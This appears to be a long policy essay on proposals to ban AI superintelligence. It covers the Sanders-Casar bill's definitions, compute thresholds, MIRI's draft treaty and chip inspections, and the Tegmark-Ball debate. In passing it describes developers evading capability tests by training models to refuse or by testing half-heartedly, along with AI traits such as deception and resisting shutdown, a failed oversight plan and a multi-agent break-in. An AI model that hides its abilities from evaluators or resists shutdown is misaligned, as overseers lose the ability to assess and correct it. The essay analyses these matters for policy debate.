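### Ball and Alexander on the Statement

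When the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, Dean Ball objected that any workable version of it "would not feel nice to sign", as thezvi reports. People who agree on one sentence may well disagree once someone adds a definition, an enforcer and a penalty. Ball also asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building it, according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. If nobody can, meeting the condition for lifting the prohibition would require breaking it.

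Scott Alexander replied that a statement of agreement need not be a statute, and that it lets people discover how many others share their view so they can work out the specifics afterwards. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark compared the Statement with the campaign against child labour, whose supporters he said were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence is.

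Alexander is right about the Statement. It carries no legal penalties, so its signatories could leave the details for later. They also asked for scientific consensus, not proof, and engineers often agree that a bridge will stand before it is built. Ball could reply that engineers can rely on experience with thousands of earlier bridges, while no one has yet built a superintelligence.

Ball has the stronger argument in the exchange about child labour. A legislator can define a child by picking an age, and a birth certificate will settle most disputes. Nothing similar exists for superintelligence, so Alexander's reply succeeds only if somebody can eventually write a statute that defines it.

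### The Ban Act's two definitions

Sanders and Casar first tried to define superintelligence in their summary of 3 September, which proposed banning any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition covered human-level AI, which Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes as matching or exceeding people at most cognitive tasks. It arguably covered some less capable systems too, since "a broad range" could be less than "most". On the same day, Sanders's office described a narrower ban, on systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

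By 23 September they had chosen the narrower definition. The release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Matching people is no longer enough, and the system must outperform them in more than half of whatever a court counts as a domain. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's own wording is "most domains or tasks".

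The sponsors also revised the second half of the definition, which covers systems able to disempower humanity. The summary gave "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as an example, but the release mentions only overthrowing it. That is an improvement, because a program that isn't especially clever might "undermine" a government by spreading false rumours about an election.

The change was smaller than the release suggests. According to Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, the bill still covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. How easy that is depends on who modifies the system, so the developer of an open-weight model might be held responsible for an ability that a skilled stranger could add in a weekend.

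The ordinary meaning of the word will not help a judge either. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September Trump ordered federal documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In official usage the term could soon cover software as simple as a spam filter, so a ban would depend entirely on its own definitions.

### Whose performance?

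Neither wording specifies whether a machine has to beat a typical adult, a specialist in each field, or the best person alive. The strongest models of late 2026 would fall on different sides of the line depending on which comparison applies. An unreleased Claude model failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but according to Outlook India it raised a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, with a proof that a computer can check. Very few mathematicians could do that. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Outlook India summarises it, found that current systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps and generate false information.

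The table applies both wordings to an imaginary model with that sort of profile, assuming a court has agreed on ten domains. The counts are invented.

| Compared with | Domains where the model at least matches | Domains where it exceeds | "Match or exceed", "a broad range" | "Exceeds", "most" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 8 | 7 | Banned | Banned |
| A specialist in each domain | 5 | 3 | Probably banned | Allowed |
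| The best person alive in each domain | 2 | 1 | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The revision of 23 September changes the result only in the middle row. The choice of comparison matters more, and the sponsors left it open. The Statement's signatories handled this better by specifying "all humans", "significantly" and "essentially all" tasks. Under their definition, the imaginary model would be legal whichever ten domains a court chose.

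The choice of domains also matters. Around the time of the Statement, Tegmark, Bengio and others proposed a measure of human-level AI that divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, mathematics and memory, and compares AI with a well-educated adult. Marketing AI Institute reports that GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 an estimated 57 percent, with high marks in knowledge and mathematics and serious weaknesses in memory and speed.

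A court could not simply adopt such a score. If the domains count equally, one model could reach 60 percent by fully matching an adult in six of them and scoring nothing in the other four, while another could reach it by performing at 60 percent of the adult level in all ten. Only the first matches people in most domains. Counting "tasks" instead of "domains" would change the results again, because a list drawn from office work would favour the machine far more than one that included calming a frightened patient or running a building site.

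To convict someone, a prosecutor would need to know which domains count, whose performance sets the standard, how the system performed, and what the defendant knew about it. Congress or the new department can settle the first two in advance because they are policy choices. The developer holds most of the evidence on the other two, in its internal test results, unreleased models and correspondence. The bill would let officials inspect models before release, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Employees could also provide evidence. Teknofilo reports that staff without decision-making roles could face a ten-year ban from the industry, with possible exemptions for whistleblowers, so an engineer would have a strong reason to report a violation early.

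Only the catastrophe itself could prove that a system meets the part of the definition about destroying or disempowering humanity. A court would therefore have to rely on experts' forecasts, and the experts disagree widely.

### Why the line has to come early

Campaigners could avoid much of this uncertainty by setting a very high threshold. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass every intellectual activity of any person "however clever". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes him alongside Tegmark, who said that an AI or a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count". The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also uses the term only for AI smarter than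 humans at all cognitive tasks.

A ban based on these definitions would rarely cover a harmless system, but it might apply too late. A machine that beat everyone at everything except one minor skill would be legal under Good's definition. If the campaigners are right about the danger, such a machine might already be beyond anyone's control. A law meant to prevent superintelligence therefore has to forbid something that comes before it, and some of what it forbids will prove harmless.

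The sponsors dealt with the problem of definition through the precursor clause, which would outlaw any system that shows at least one of six traits. Teknofilo lists these as speeding up AI research, helping to design weapons, deceiving people, self-modification, getting into protected systems without permission and resisting shutdown. Reason objects that the clause already covers the models the leading companies have built, and quotes the sponsors' own September release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI".

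Reason is probably right about what the bill covers, but the sponsors may not consider that a mistake. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. He wants to stop some current work. That may be bad policy, but the objection is to the bill's breadth.

Vagueness is a bigger problem in the clause's general definition, under which a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. If the six traits are only examples, a prosecutor could argue for a seventh, such as a good memory. American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes presented a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had been imagining the ordinary version of each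 crime and guessing how dangerous it was. The Court contrasted this with asking whether somebody's actual conduct was risky, which juries do regularly. Applying "could lead to superintelligence" would involve a similar guess about a machine that nobody has built. Asking whether a particular model can help design a nerve agent is closer to judging actual conduct.

The recklessness requirement would do little to protect the leading companies. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it, and these companies publish reports on their own models' dangerous abilities. The requirement would protect a student who unknowingly downloaded a forbidden model.

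### Tests for dangerous abilities

Testing for specific traits is still more precise than comparing a machine with humanity, but the tester has to decide how much of each trait is too much. METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. According to Reason, people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Congress could avoid this dispute by putting a number in the law, but it would also have to say how to measure the acceleration. The acceleration depends partly on the company, because the same model would speed up a well-equipped laboratory more than a poorly equipped one.

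"Uplift" in weapons design has a similar gap, because the amount of uplift depends on whether a model is compared with a university library, an ordinary search engine or last year's models. Many useful abilities are also dangerous. An engineer who tests a bank's defences needs a tool that can break into it, but the bill would prohibit a system for having that ability, however its owner used it.

The bill may also ban some safety research. Some researchers train models to deceive to learn how to detect deception. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing or funding such a system, and reports of its text mention no exemption for research. An exemption would be easy to write, but it would give companies a reason to call their most advanced work safety research.

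Developers could also evade a capability test without much difficulty. A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, since better instructions or tools may bring the ability out later. A developer could train its model to refuse dangerous requests, which would hide the ability without removing it. It could also test half-heartedly and report that it found nothing.

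Even honest tests would produce many false alarms if dangerous systems were rare. Suppose the department examines 40 models a year and one of them is dangerous. A test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones would flag, on average, 0.9 dangerous models and 3.9 harmless ones. About four in five flagged models would be harmless, so a flag could reasonably justify a closer inspection but not a prison sentence.

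### Counting computation

The sponsors used a simpler measure for the temporary pause. It defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or individual calculations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that integer and floating-point operations both count, so a company could not avoid the threshold by switching to a different kind of arithmetic.

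A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the practical speed of Nvidia's H100, would take almost 800 years to reach this figure, and 10,000 such chips would take about a month. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice as many operations to train. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure as a threshold, above which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. This imposes extra duties on the developer but does not require a halt.

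A developer can comply with a computation threshold without guessing how intelligent the result will be, because it knows before it starts how much computation it plans to use. But computation is only loosely related to danger. A company could train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one and stay below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for how many copies of a model someone runs, although a large group of agents acting together carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

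The bill lets the new secretary adjust the threshold every year, but no single threshold can keep covering dangerous models while sparing harmless ones, because those goals require adjustments in opposite directions. Better training methods reduce the computation that a given ability requires. If they cut it to a third each year, a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would take only 10²⁵ in 2028, and the secretary would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models. But computing also gets cheaper, so a lower threshold would cover more and more firms, including those whose models predict the weather.

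The law's treatment of systems above the threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system except to remove precursor traits or disable it, according to Teknofilo. A company whose released model gave patients the wrong drug doses apparently could not retrain it to correct the error, because bad medical advice is not a precursor trait. The pause could not end before the new department was "fully staffed", so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, even if he opposed the pause.

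The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* uses an even more measurable line, defining an AI data centre by its buildings, equipment and server racks. An inspector could settle most cases by visiting the site. But a moratorium on construction would stop a centre that served hospitals as well as one that trained a superintelligence, and would not affect training in existing centres.

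### Banning an act

A law could instead prohibit something people do, such as letting an AI system build its successor without human help. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement would take this approach. To tell whether it was complying, a company would need to know only how it ran its own research, and its records would supply much of the evidence.

If a law bans AI from developing its successor "unaided", a company can comply by having one engineer press a button. Outlook India reports that fully autonomous development of a successor has not happened yet, so the ban would restrict little now and might never apply. Removing the word "unaided" could make it illegal for a programmer to let a model finish a line of code.

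Requiring human approval for each change would not be enough by itself. A reviewer who had to approve 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. A useful rule would have to specify what the reviewer must understand, and perhaps limit how much computation AI-directed experiments may use between reviews. Companies would still dispute which experiments an AI had directed, but they could settle many of these disputes from logs.

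Casar has not yet solved the problem of definition. Reason notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the Ban Act, without a definition. When an interviewer asked Casar how the narrower ban would work, he referred to the Ban Act.

### Separating the trigger from the crime

Most of these problems are worst when a law uses one imprecise definition to determine both whom the government may examine and whom it may imprison. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, shows how to separate the two. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports that the bill's evaluation programme would have to assess systems that "match or exceed human cognition across most domains". That wording is nearly as loose as the Ban Act's, but a system that meets it is only assessed, so an official who reads it too broadly wastes some of a company's time.

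Congress could build a prohibition on the same principle. Developers would have to notify the department of any system above a computation threshold, and the department would run published tests with named tasks, named human comparison groups and numerical limits. A company unsure about a planned system could ask for a ruling before training it. Only people who hid results or defied a written order to stop could go to prison, and a jury can understand both offences.

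This would answer the charge of vagueness, since nobody could go to prison without warning. It would not answer the charge of breadth, because the limits would still have to be set below superintelligence and some harmless systems would exceed them. It would also bring back the approval queue that Sacks attacked. The objection succeeds against the Ban Act's present wording, particularly "could lead to" and the bare comparison with "human" performance, but not against a ban in general. The sponsors will soon have a chance to redraft, since bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They will have to decide which useful systems to give up, and Ball suspected the Statement's signatories would not enjoy putting their names to such a choice.

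## Whether a ban could be enforced without dangerous powers

Even a well-drafted ban would need an enforcer, and some opponents fear that enforcer more than superintelligence. They reason that if a single superintelligence could end human control of the world, as ban supporters believe, a ban would have to hold in every country until researchers knew how to build one safely, which might take decades. The enforcer would need to know what every large computer on Earth was doing and be able to stop any of them, by force if the owner refused. Anyone it abused would have nowhere to flee and no rival power to appeal to. Dean Ball had this kind of organisation in mind when he said that its powers would frighten him more than superintelligence.

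Ban supporters accept much of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The researchers estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, this would probably gain only a couple of years. They therefore want a global halt, potentially for decades. They say bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous.

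### Tegmark and Ball

In late 2025, the podcast host Liron Shapira hosted *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate between Tegmark, a prominent advocate of a ban, and Ball, a careful critic of one. Tegmark began by saying that American law regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. A company that wants to sell a drug or an aircraft must first satisfy independent experts that the product is safe enough, and he wanted the same rule for AI.

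Ball said a ban would have to exempt some approved group, since nobody can test a superintelligence without building at least large parts of one. That group would have a monopoly, he said, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel".

Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and each company would have to persuade an "FDA for AI" that its system would not cause them. He said the FDA has no rule specifically against drugs that cause missing limbs. It requires clinical trials, which can reveal side effects that nobody thought to forbid. His example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had maimed over 100,000 American babies. The actual history supports his argument better. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in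 the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it.

Ball answered that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a chemical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He could not see an equivalent for a system that can do almost anything. He argued that a regulator of such a general technology would have authority over much of the economy, and that people whose jobs or profits AI threatened would use the regulator to block useful systems.

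He said that if the Supreme Court had to vote publicly on each new model, and only on whether it was likely to take over the world, he would oppose the law but not worry about the verdicts. He would worry about a panel of unions and other interested parties deciding whether a model was good for the economy. Tegmark agreed that this could go wrong and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative argument that a system would not overthrow the US government.

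Ball argued more broadly against regulating before harm occurs. Americans usually build a technology first, then courts deal with the injuries, engineers turn experience into standards, and governments adopt those standards. He expected this to take a decade or more for AI. He argued that rules written before that experience lock in their writers' beliefs. The FDA tests drugs on large groups because its founders thought a disease was much the same in everyone. Many cancers need treatment designed for one patient, but an industry now depends on the old kind of trial.

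Tegmark thought this approach had worked for fire and cars but fails when one mistake is too many, which is why people aren't allowed to buy hydrogen bombs and pay for the damage afterwards. Ball conceded that lawsuits are useless after extinction and that extreme risks can justify other policies. For biological weapons, he preferred controls at physical chokepoints, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which he had worked on in the Trump administration. He thought rules on software were very hard to enforce. That reasoning is an argument for regulating AI through its chips.

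When Shapira asked for their odds of catastrophe, Ball said the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people was "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark said the chance of losing control was above 90 percent if companies remained free to release superintelligence without any approval. He cited a paper he wrote with MIT students in which a popular plan for supervising very capable AI failed 92 percent of the time in the most optimistic scenario. The two men's estimates measure different things, since Tegmark assumed there would be no regulation and relied on a model of one method of control. Ball's figure deserves even less weight because, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he later wrote that he had made it up on the spot since he considers the whole concept unserious.

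Ball gave reasons for his estimate in a written reply to Congressman Beyer. He said that researchers had made more progress on alignment than many of them expected a decade ago. He also argued that companies will refuse to pool their data, so no single AI will know everything, and that the practical returns to intelligence are very high but not infinite. He made an exception for biology, where he could imagine an AI designing a weapon that wiped out humanity. The argument about data looks weaker since the Hugging Face break-in, because an agent that can break into a company's systems doesn't need the company to share its data.

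Ball's worst fear was tyranny, so Shapira was only partly right to conclude that the two men's policies simply follow from their odds. Ball described a state in which a few people control a tool of violence, a middle class lives on legal privileges, and a large underclass has very little power. He thought this "very likely", worse than a Chinese lead, and more likely still under many kinds of regulation, including licensing. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, quotes him fearing that attempts to control AI will lock society into a bad arrangement and "bring about the world that we do not want".

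Both debaters wanted safety standards eventually, supported precautions against engineered diseases and were glad that Trump's AI Action Plan, which Ball helped write, did not mention superintelligence. Ball was open to requiring companies to give guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the details.

Near the end he correctly remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. An approval agency in Washington would not need a world authority, but it would not stop anyone abroad. It would also judge systems that companies had already built, whereas the signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who signed the Statement, admitted that defending it with the FDA as a model supports Ball's view that it will be hard to turn into policy. Tegmark had a good answer to the claim that AI cannot have safety standards,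 but he didn't answer the fear of a global cartel.

### Thiel's Antichrist and Andreessen's single AI

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, put that fear in religious terms. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy who rules the world before its end. He argued that such a figure would now win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering a single world state to prevent it. In recordings that reached the press, he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

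Thiel's argument is mostly rhetoric. Whether a warning about extinction is true doesn't depend on who might exploit it, yet by his reasoning people become more suspect the more serious the danger they describe. He was also talking about people who want to halt science in general, while the Statement's signatories want to halt one project, and most of them are enthusiastic about the rest of science.

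Two of his claims still deserve an answer. Frightened people do hand governments powers they would otherwise refuse, and governments are slow to give them back. A world state would also be worse than an equally cruel national one because nobody could leave it, whereas a dissident in East Germany could at least try to reach the West.

Marc Andreessen warned in 2026 of a future with one permitted AI. This misdescribes a ban on superintelligence, which would leave any number of companies free to sell weaker models. His warning better fits what might happen when a ban ended. MIRI's drafters suggest that one condition for lifting restrictions could be a single, globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously. If that project built the first superintelligence, it would be the only one permitted, and Ball's approved group would be running it.

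### Counting chips

Enforcement is possible because the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. According to MIRI's researchers, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses to print extremely fine circuits. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need.

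A column in TechCentral.ie says that cutting off the supply of chips is attractive because governments could use it to stop people training models, whereas nobody can stop them writing code. The columnist doubts that governments would agree to this, because a country that stayed outside the restrictions would gain a huge economic advantage. Competitors of the chip-equipment maker ASML might also catch up, and China is building its own chip industry.

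*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed public plan for using this chokepoint. It limits the number of calculations used to train a model, as the pause in the Ban Act does, but its limits are much lower than the Act's 10²⁵.

| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Developers must report larger training runs in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
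| 10²³ operations | Nobody may do more further training than this on a model that existed before the treaty |
| 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may train a new model with more than this |
| 16 H100 chips, or equivalent | Owners must keep any larger cluster at a registered site open to inspection |

The treaty would barely affect most hobbyists. Its rule on clusters would affect very few individuals, because sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, those chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

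The ban would affect AI companies immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train its equivalent again. By mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Customers could keep using these, but developers could improve them only slightly. TechCentral.ie's columnist writes that the threshold would leave today's AI applications unaffected, but this is true only of running them. The drafters would allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

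Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and informants. Owners would keep their chips, though some smaller owners would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which can carry enough data to run a model but not to train one. The drafters think that chips could eventually report their own activity, so fewer inspectors would be needed on site, but they expect the technology to take two to five years to develop.

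This is a lot of monitoring, but it falls on buildings that companies already guard and meter. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present. On their own, the rules on chips don't come close to justifying Thiel's fears.

### Two governments and everyone else

MIRI's draft agreement would leave most of the spying, policing and punishing to individual countries rather than create a world state, while a technical body coordinated inspections. The agreement's decision-making is more troubling. An Executive Council with two founding members, the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The council would act only by consensus, either member could veto the technical body's decisions, and amendments would take effect when the council agreed on them. A country like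 Brazil could recommend a change but could not pass or block one.

The United States and China would be almost impossible to police. A government that suspected a secret data centre could request a surprise inspection, which the host would have to allow within 24 hours. But the council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so each of these two countries, the most capable of cheating, could veto a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even under that rule, no government had ever requested one as of 2025.

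The treaty would also authorise attacks. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in a country that had not signed. The drafters call this a last resort. The attacker could not annex territory or change a regime, and would have to explain the attack publicly. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. But the council would need consensus for that too, so the United States and China could each block condemnation of their own attacks.

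The drafters reply that countries already act this way. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges with a computer worm around 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Writing the practice down at least sets limits on it. But it would also give two governments a legal right to do what they now have to justify to the rest of the world, and either could use that right as an excuse to cripple a rival's computing industry.

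Negotiators could correct these drafting faults. The present draft provides for a review conference every three years but has no expiry date. Negotiators could make the treaty expire unless member countries renewed it, bar an accused country from voting on its own case, and add members to the council. These changes would weaken Ball's objection somewhat, but larger councils are slower, and one too slow to stop a secret project would defeat the treaty's purpose.

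### Bombs and germs

Connor Leahy, a campaigner against superintelligence, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that governments should first prevent superintelligence and then regulate related technologies by learning from other high-risk fields, according to openparliament.ca. Weapons treaties offer more useful lessons for prevention, because they show what a long prohibition requires.

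The record of nuclear arms control is encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Limiting their spread has not required tyranny, and citizens of the inspected countries rarely notice the inspectors.

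India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. That is a good result for nuclear weapons, because the world has survived each new nuclear power. MIRI's drafters regard even one superintelligence built by a country outside their agreement as comparable to a mass thermonuclear war. By that standard, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed four times.

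The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing and employed tens of thousands of people in it. An anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Diplomats later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

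The Soviet Union watched its citizens more closely than almost any other state and still hid this programme for years. Surveillance powers can therefore oppress ordinary people without assuring other countries that a state is complying. This weakens the case that a sufficiently intrusive treaty would be effective, since a government that monitors every laboratory can also protect its own secret one.

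The nuclear and biological weapons treaties differed partly because of the weapons. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, conspicuous plants. Germ weapons can be made in an ordinary laboratory with equipment that vaccine makers also use. An AI ban enacted now would resemble the nuclear case, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. As training got cheaper, the ban would come to resemble the biological case more.

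### Cheaper training

MIRI's researchers argue that a treaty controlling only chips could not last, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given AI ability. They cite a 2024 estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued, the largest cluster that could safely go unregistered would have to shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would fall below a single chip in about two and a half years, and inspectors would have to start tracking ordinary computers. The researchers doubt that this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway.

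Suppose that training a dangerous model would initially take 10²⁷ operations, and that a secret project could spend two years on the training run. Since 16 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in that time, the project would need 16,000 of them. If training methods become *g* times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed falls to 16,000/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table compares the estimated trend, in which *g* is 3, with a case in which restrictions on research have slowed it to 1.5.

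| Years after the ban | Chips needed if *g* = 3 | Chips needed if *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 7,100 |
| 4 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 22 | 1,400 |

The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A secret project might therefore be hard to find after two or three years on the estimated trend, and very hard after five. With slower progress, agencies' ability to find it would remain uncertain for more than six years. The 10²⁷ figure is only an assumption, but a tenfold error either way would move the dates by about two years on the estimated trend.

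The average may also be misleading. In the 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving by itself, or about two years of normal progress. The estimate also dates from before AI did much of the research. METR found a recent acceleration in Anthropic's models, which suggests that the pace may have risen, although METR measured performance on tasks, not the efficiency of training.

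Open-weight models make the problem worse, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The best open models trail the frontier by only a few months. The treaty would let people keep running them but would forbid more than 10²³ operations of further training. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that limit in about ten weeks, and inspectors could not detect the violation by counting chips alone.

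Developers can also spread training over many small sites. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters over the internet, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, which would put it above the treaty's reporting threshold, yet each group was only half the size that owners would have to register. The treaty's definition would count the 14 groups as one cluster because they worked on the same task, but an inspector would have to monitor the traffic between them, not just the buildings, to notice this. A model of this size is tiny by 2026 standards, and large runs over slow connections are much harder, so this is a possible future problem more than a present loophole.

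### Policing research

MIRI proposes restricting research that makes AI training cheaper. Governments would forbid work on better general training methods, training spread across hidden sites, and more efficient AI chips. They would also forbid funding, teaching or publishing this research. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside their companies.

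The objection to dangerous powers is strongest against this rule, because inspectors enforcing it have to judge what people know and say. Its drafters say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They expect the burden to fall on a small group, since the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, relevant hardware companies employ around a million, and millions more have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. An agency that started with a list of those 5,000 researchers would have good reason to add to it whenever an outsider discovered something useful.

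The United States has tried something similar with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case when the information came out elsewhere, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. The law is still in force after 80 years, which supports the claim that governments don't give such powers back. Yet physics has flourished since, and few Americans would say that nuclear secrecy had taken away their freedom.

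AI research has many more everyday uses than bomb design does. A better way to train a language model might also help a hospital read scans or a company cut its electricity bill. The treaty's drafters would allow work on specific applications, but officials would have to decide in thousands of cases whether an idea was specific enough. A less intrusive treaty could control chips and leave research alone, but it would probably work for only a few years. That might be enough for people who want time to study the danger, but not for those who want a halt of decades.

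### Who would hold power without a ban

Ban supporters reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than any treaty would. MIRI's drafters admit that a government could abuse their system, which centralises computing and tracks researchers. But they think that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might gain more economic and military power than anyone has ever had. Tegmark told Shapira that people as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders fear workers becoming dependent on handouts from whoever owns the machines.

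This reply assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which many ban supporters deny. They can still argue that losing control and concentrating power would both be terrible, but the argument about power adds little for Tegmark, who expects humans to lose control in nine cases out of ten. It should matter most to Ball, who thinks that AI will probably remain controllable and that the most likely disaster is rule by a small group. He and MIRI's researchers fear the same kind of tyranny but disagree about whether licensing or racing would produce it.

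Competition is the best reason to side with Ball. If several companies in several countries had superintelligences of similar strength, none of them could easily dictate to the others, and so far the leading companies have stayed close together. A treaty between Washington and Beijing, by contrast, would deliberately give two governments control over everyone else's most advanced computing. But competition protects people only if no company pulls far ahead, and a system that quickly improved itself could let one do so. Competition would also have to protect ordinary citizens from the companies themselves, because five companies that no longer needed workers could keep one another in check while ignoring everyone else.

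A government that abused the treaty would depend on thousands of inspectors, technicians and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order or leak a document. MIRI's drafters propose to protect such people, cancel secrecy agreements that would silence them and offer them asylum abroad. By contrast, the owner of a superintelligence that could run factories, police and weapons would need hardly anyone's consent. Countries can also leave a treaty, as North Korea did, which makes a ban easier to break but also makes a tyranny built on the ban easier to escape. People probably could not take back power from a superintelligence or its owner.

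Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible and likely to concentrate power should therefore prefer the risks of enforcing a ban, provided the treaty has better safeguards than MIRI's draft. Those who think it is impossible, or that many companies will have it at once, should not accept permanent inspections to prevent it. Ball's made-up 0.01 percent doesn't resolve this disagreement because it estimates the chance of a takeover by machines, and he never estimated the chance of tyranny with or without a ban.

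The longer a ban is delayed, the more power governments would need to enforce it. The drafters wrote in 2025 that inspectors could focus on training because existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. They warned that if models could do so, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would be more invasive. If Claude now leads even roughly as much of Anthropic's research as the company reports, governments enforcing a ban that started in 2027 might have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, which the drafters had hoped to avoid.

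## The money behind the opposition

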